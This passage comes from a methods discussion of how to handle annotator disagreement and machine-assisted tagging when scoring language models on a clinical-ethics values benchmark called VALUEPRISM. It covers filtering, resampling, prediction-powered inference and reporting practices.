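The disputed cases are also likely to differ from the rest. Suppose a benchmark has 30 cases in which a competent adult refuses treatment and 20 in which a surrogate requests it. A model follows the patient in 27 of the 30 and the surrogate in 8 of the 20. If annotators can't agree on whether a surrogate's request counts as autonomy, the team drops those 20 cases and reports that the model respects autonomy 90% of the time. Including them would lower the figure to 70%. The 90% is accurate for competent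 adults, but a reader may assume that it also applies to the parents of a sick newborn. Dropping such cases from the rare-disease benchmark would remove most of what it is about, because most of its vignettes with a recorded patient type involve a decision on someone else's behalf.

Filtering therefore works best for cases made unclear by a flaw in the writing, such as a vignette that omits the number of free beds. Fixing the vignette is better still, because it keeps the case in the benchmark.

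### Keeping the disagreement

A team can publish how many annotators chose each tag instead of settling on one. For example, five of eight physicians might tag an option as neutral on justice and three might tag it as a violation. Averaging these tags gives −0.375, which would treat a dispute about whether justice is at stake as a mild violation. To avoid this, the team can pick one annotator at random for each case, use all eight of that person's tags, calculate the value profile and repeat the process a few thousand times. Mixing tags from different people within a case could create a matrix that none of them would have written. The spread of the resulting profiles shows how much they depend on who did the tagging.

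Picking an annotator at random for each case tends to understate the effect of consistent differences between annotators. A physician who thinks justice is only about scarce resources will apply that view in every case, but random picking mixes this physician's tags with those of colleagues who disagree. Calculating a separate profile from each annotator's tags keeps such differences visible, but it requires every annotator to tag every case. VALUEPRISM's eight re-annotators split the cases between them and read about 13 each on average, too few to estimate four weights with any precision.

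A stricter approach is to report only conclusions that hold under every defensible set of tags, though how strict this is depends on what counts as defensible. Suppose a model picks the autonomy option in 24 of 30 cases with undisputed tags. Another 20 cases resemble the earlier one in which a daughter requests treatment that her father refused in advance, and annotators disagree about which option autonomy favours. If either tag is defensible in each of those 20 cases, the model's share of autonomy choices could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, so the team couldn't say that the model usually favours autonomy.

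But that range includes sets of tags that no sensible annotator would produce. To get 48%, an annotator would have to count the daughter's request as autonomy only in the cases where the model turns it down. If annotators must apply one rule throughout, and the model follows the daughter in 12 of the 20 cases, the share is 72% when her request counts as autonomy and 64% when her father's refusal does. Both rules support the conclusion that the model usually favours autonomy in these cases.

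Someone still has to decide which rules and tags are defensible. Accepting every annotator's tags would include accidental mistakes, and the range of accepted tags could only widen as more people took part. Requiring a written reason, or a second annotator who independently chose the same tag, would exclude most of these mistakes. Either requirement could also exclude a careful minority view, so the team should report which tags it left out.

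### Correcting machine tags with a human sample

When there are too many cases for people to tag, a language model can tag all of them and physicians can tag a random subset. Researchers can then use the differences between the two sets of tags on that subset to correct the overall result. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method of this kind, which gives valid confidence intervals for quantities such as averages and regression coefficients without assumptions about how the model makes its predictions.

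For an average, the estimate has two parts, which *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) labels the prediction average and the bias correction:

estimate = average machine answer on the cases without human tags + average of (human answer − machine answer) on the cases with them

Suppose a team wants to know how often a model chooses an option that promotes justice in a set of 1,000 cases. A machine tags all 1,000, and physicians also tag a random 100. According to the machine's tags, the model chose a justice option in 60% of the other 900 cases and in 62 of the 100. According to the physicians' tags, it did so in 50 of the 100. The machine overcounted by 12 percentage points on the 100 cases, so the corrected estimate is 60% − 12% = 48%.

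The gain in precision depends on how closely the machine's tags match the physicians'. If they differ in 16 of the 100 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, compared with 10 for the physicians' tags alone. If they differ in 40 cases, the margin is about 13 points, and the team would have done better to ignore the machine's tags. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this problem by multiplying the machine's tags by a number λ chosen from the data. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the physicians' tags, and at λ = 1 it is the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine's tags are biased. When the tags differ in 16 cases, the best λ is about 0.65, which reduces the margin to about 7 points.

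Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, use the same idea in a method called design-based supervised learning. They first simulated what happens without a correction. Even when 90% of the machine labels were right, only 40% of the supposed 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Their method replaces each machine label with

ĝ + (R/π)(Y − ĝ)

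where ĝ is a prediction of the expert's label based partly on the machine label, Y is the expert's label, R is 1 if an expert labelled the item and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the item was in the expert sample. If experts label one item in ten, each difference they find counts ten times, to represent the nine items they didn't check as well as the one they did. The probabilities can vary, provided that the team knows them and none is zero. A team worried about justice could therefore have physicians check half of the cases with a justice tag and a tenth of the rest.

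Neither method is a ready-made solution for VALUEPRISM. Egami and colleagues designed theirs for regressions in which the uncertain labels are the outcome, but in VALUEPRISM's regression the outcome is the known choice and the uncertain tags are the predictors. VALUEPRISM also has only 50 cases, so physicians can tag all of them. Both methods are better suited to a large benchmark that counts how often a model picks an option with a certain tag.

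These corrections also carry over any disagreement between the human annotators. Suppose the 100 cases had gone to physicians who think justice is only about scarce resources, and they found a justice choice in 35 cases instead of 50. The corrected estimate would be 60% − 27% = 33% instead of 48%. Both estimates are valid in that each interval is designed to cover what that group would have found if it had tagged all 1,000 cases. When experts understand a value differently, there is no gold standard for tagging it in clinical cases, although Egami and colleagues use that term for expert labels. Calculating a separate correction for each group or annotator would at least show how much the estimates differ.

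### What a study should report

Agreement figures are most useful when they are separate for each value. VALUEPRISM has 100 tags per value, which is enough to show whether annotators tag justice much less reliably than autonomy, but not enough to measure a small difference. Each figure should come with a count of how often annotators used each tag.

Readers also need to know who the annotators were, how they were trained and whether they helped build the benchmark. They equally need to know whether the annotators started from a blank matrix or saw a language model's tags, what instructions they had and whether they discussed the cases before annotating them.

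The study should also report whose tags each coefficient includes. When Chandak and colleagues counted VALUEPRISM's tags as an additional annotator, alpha rose from 0.527 to 0.620. Agreement among the physicians was unchanged, and the increase came from their tags being closer to the benchmark's than to each other's. This may be partly because they remembered cases they had helped to build or approve.

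A study that infers priorities from choices should repeat its main results under alternative tags, as Chandak and colleagues did with the physicians' majority tags. Some cases may break the benchmark's rules under the new tags, for example because only one value is still at stake. Chandak and colleagues kept such cases when they removed tags at random. Keeping them avoids filtering out disputed cases, but the study should report how many there are, because a choice in such a case may no longer involve a trade-off. Publishing each annotator's tags under an anonymous identifier would let others run these checks. VALUEPRISM's cases, recorded choices and analysis code are already public, so anyone with another set of tags for the 50 cases can recalculate the profiles without collecting new answers.
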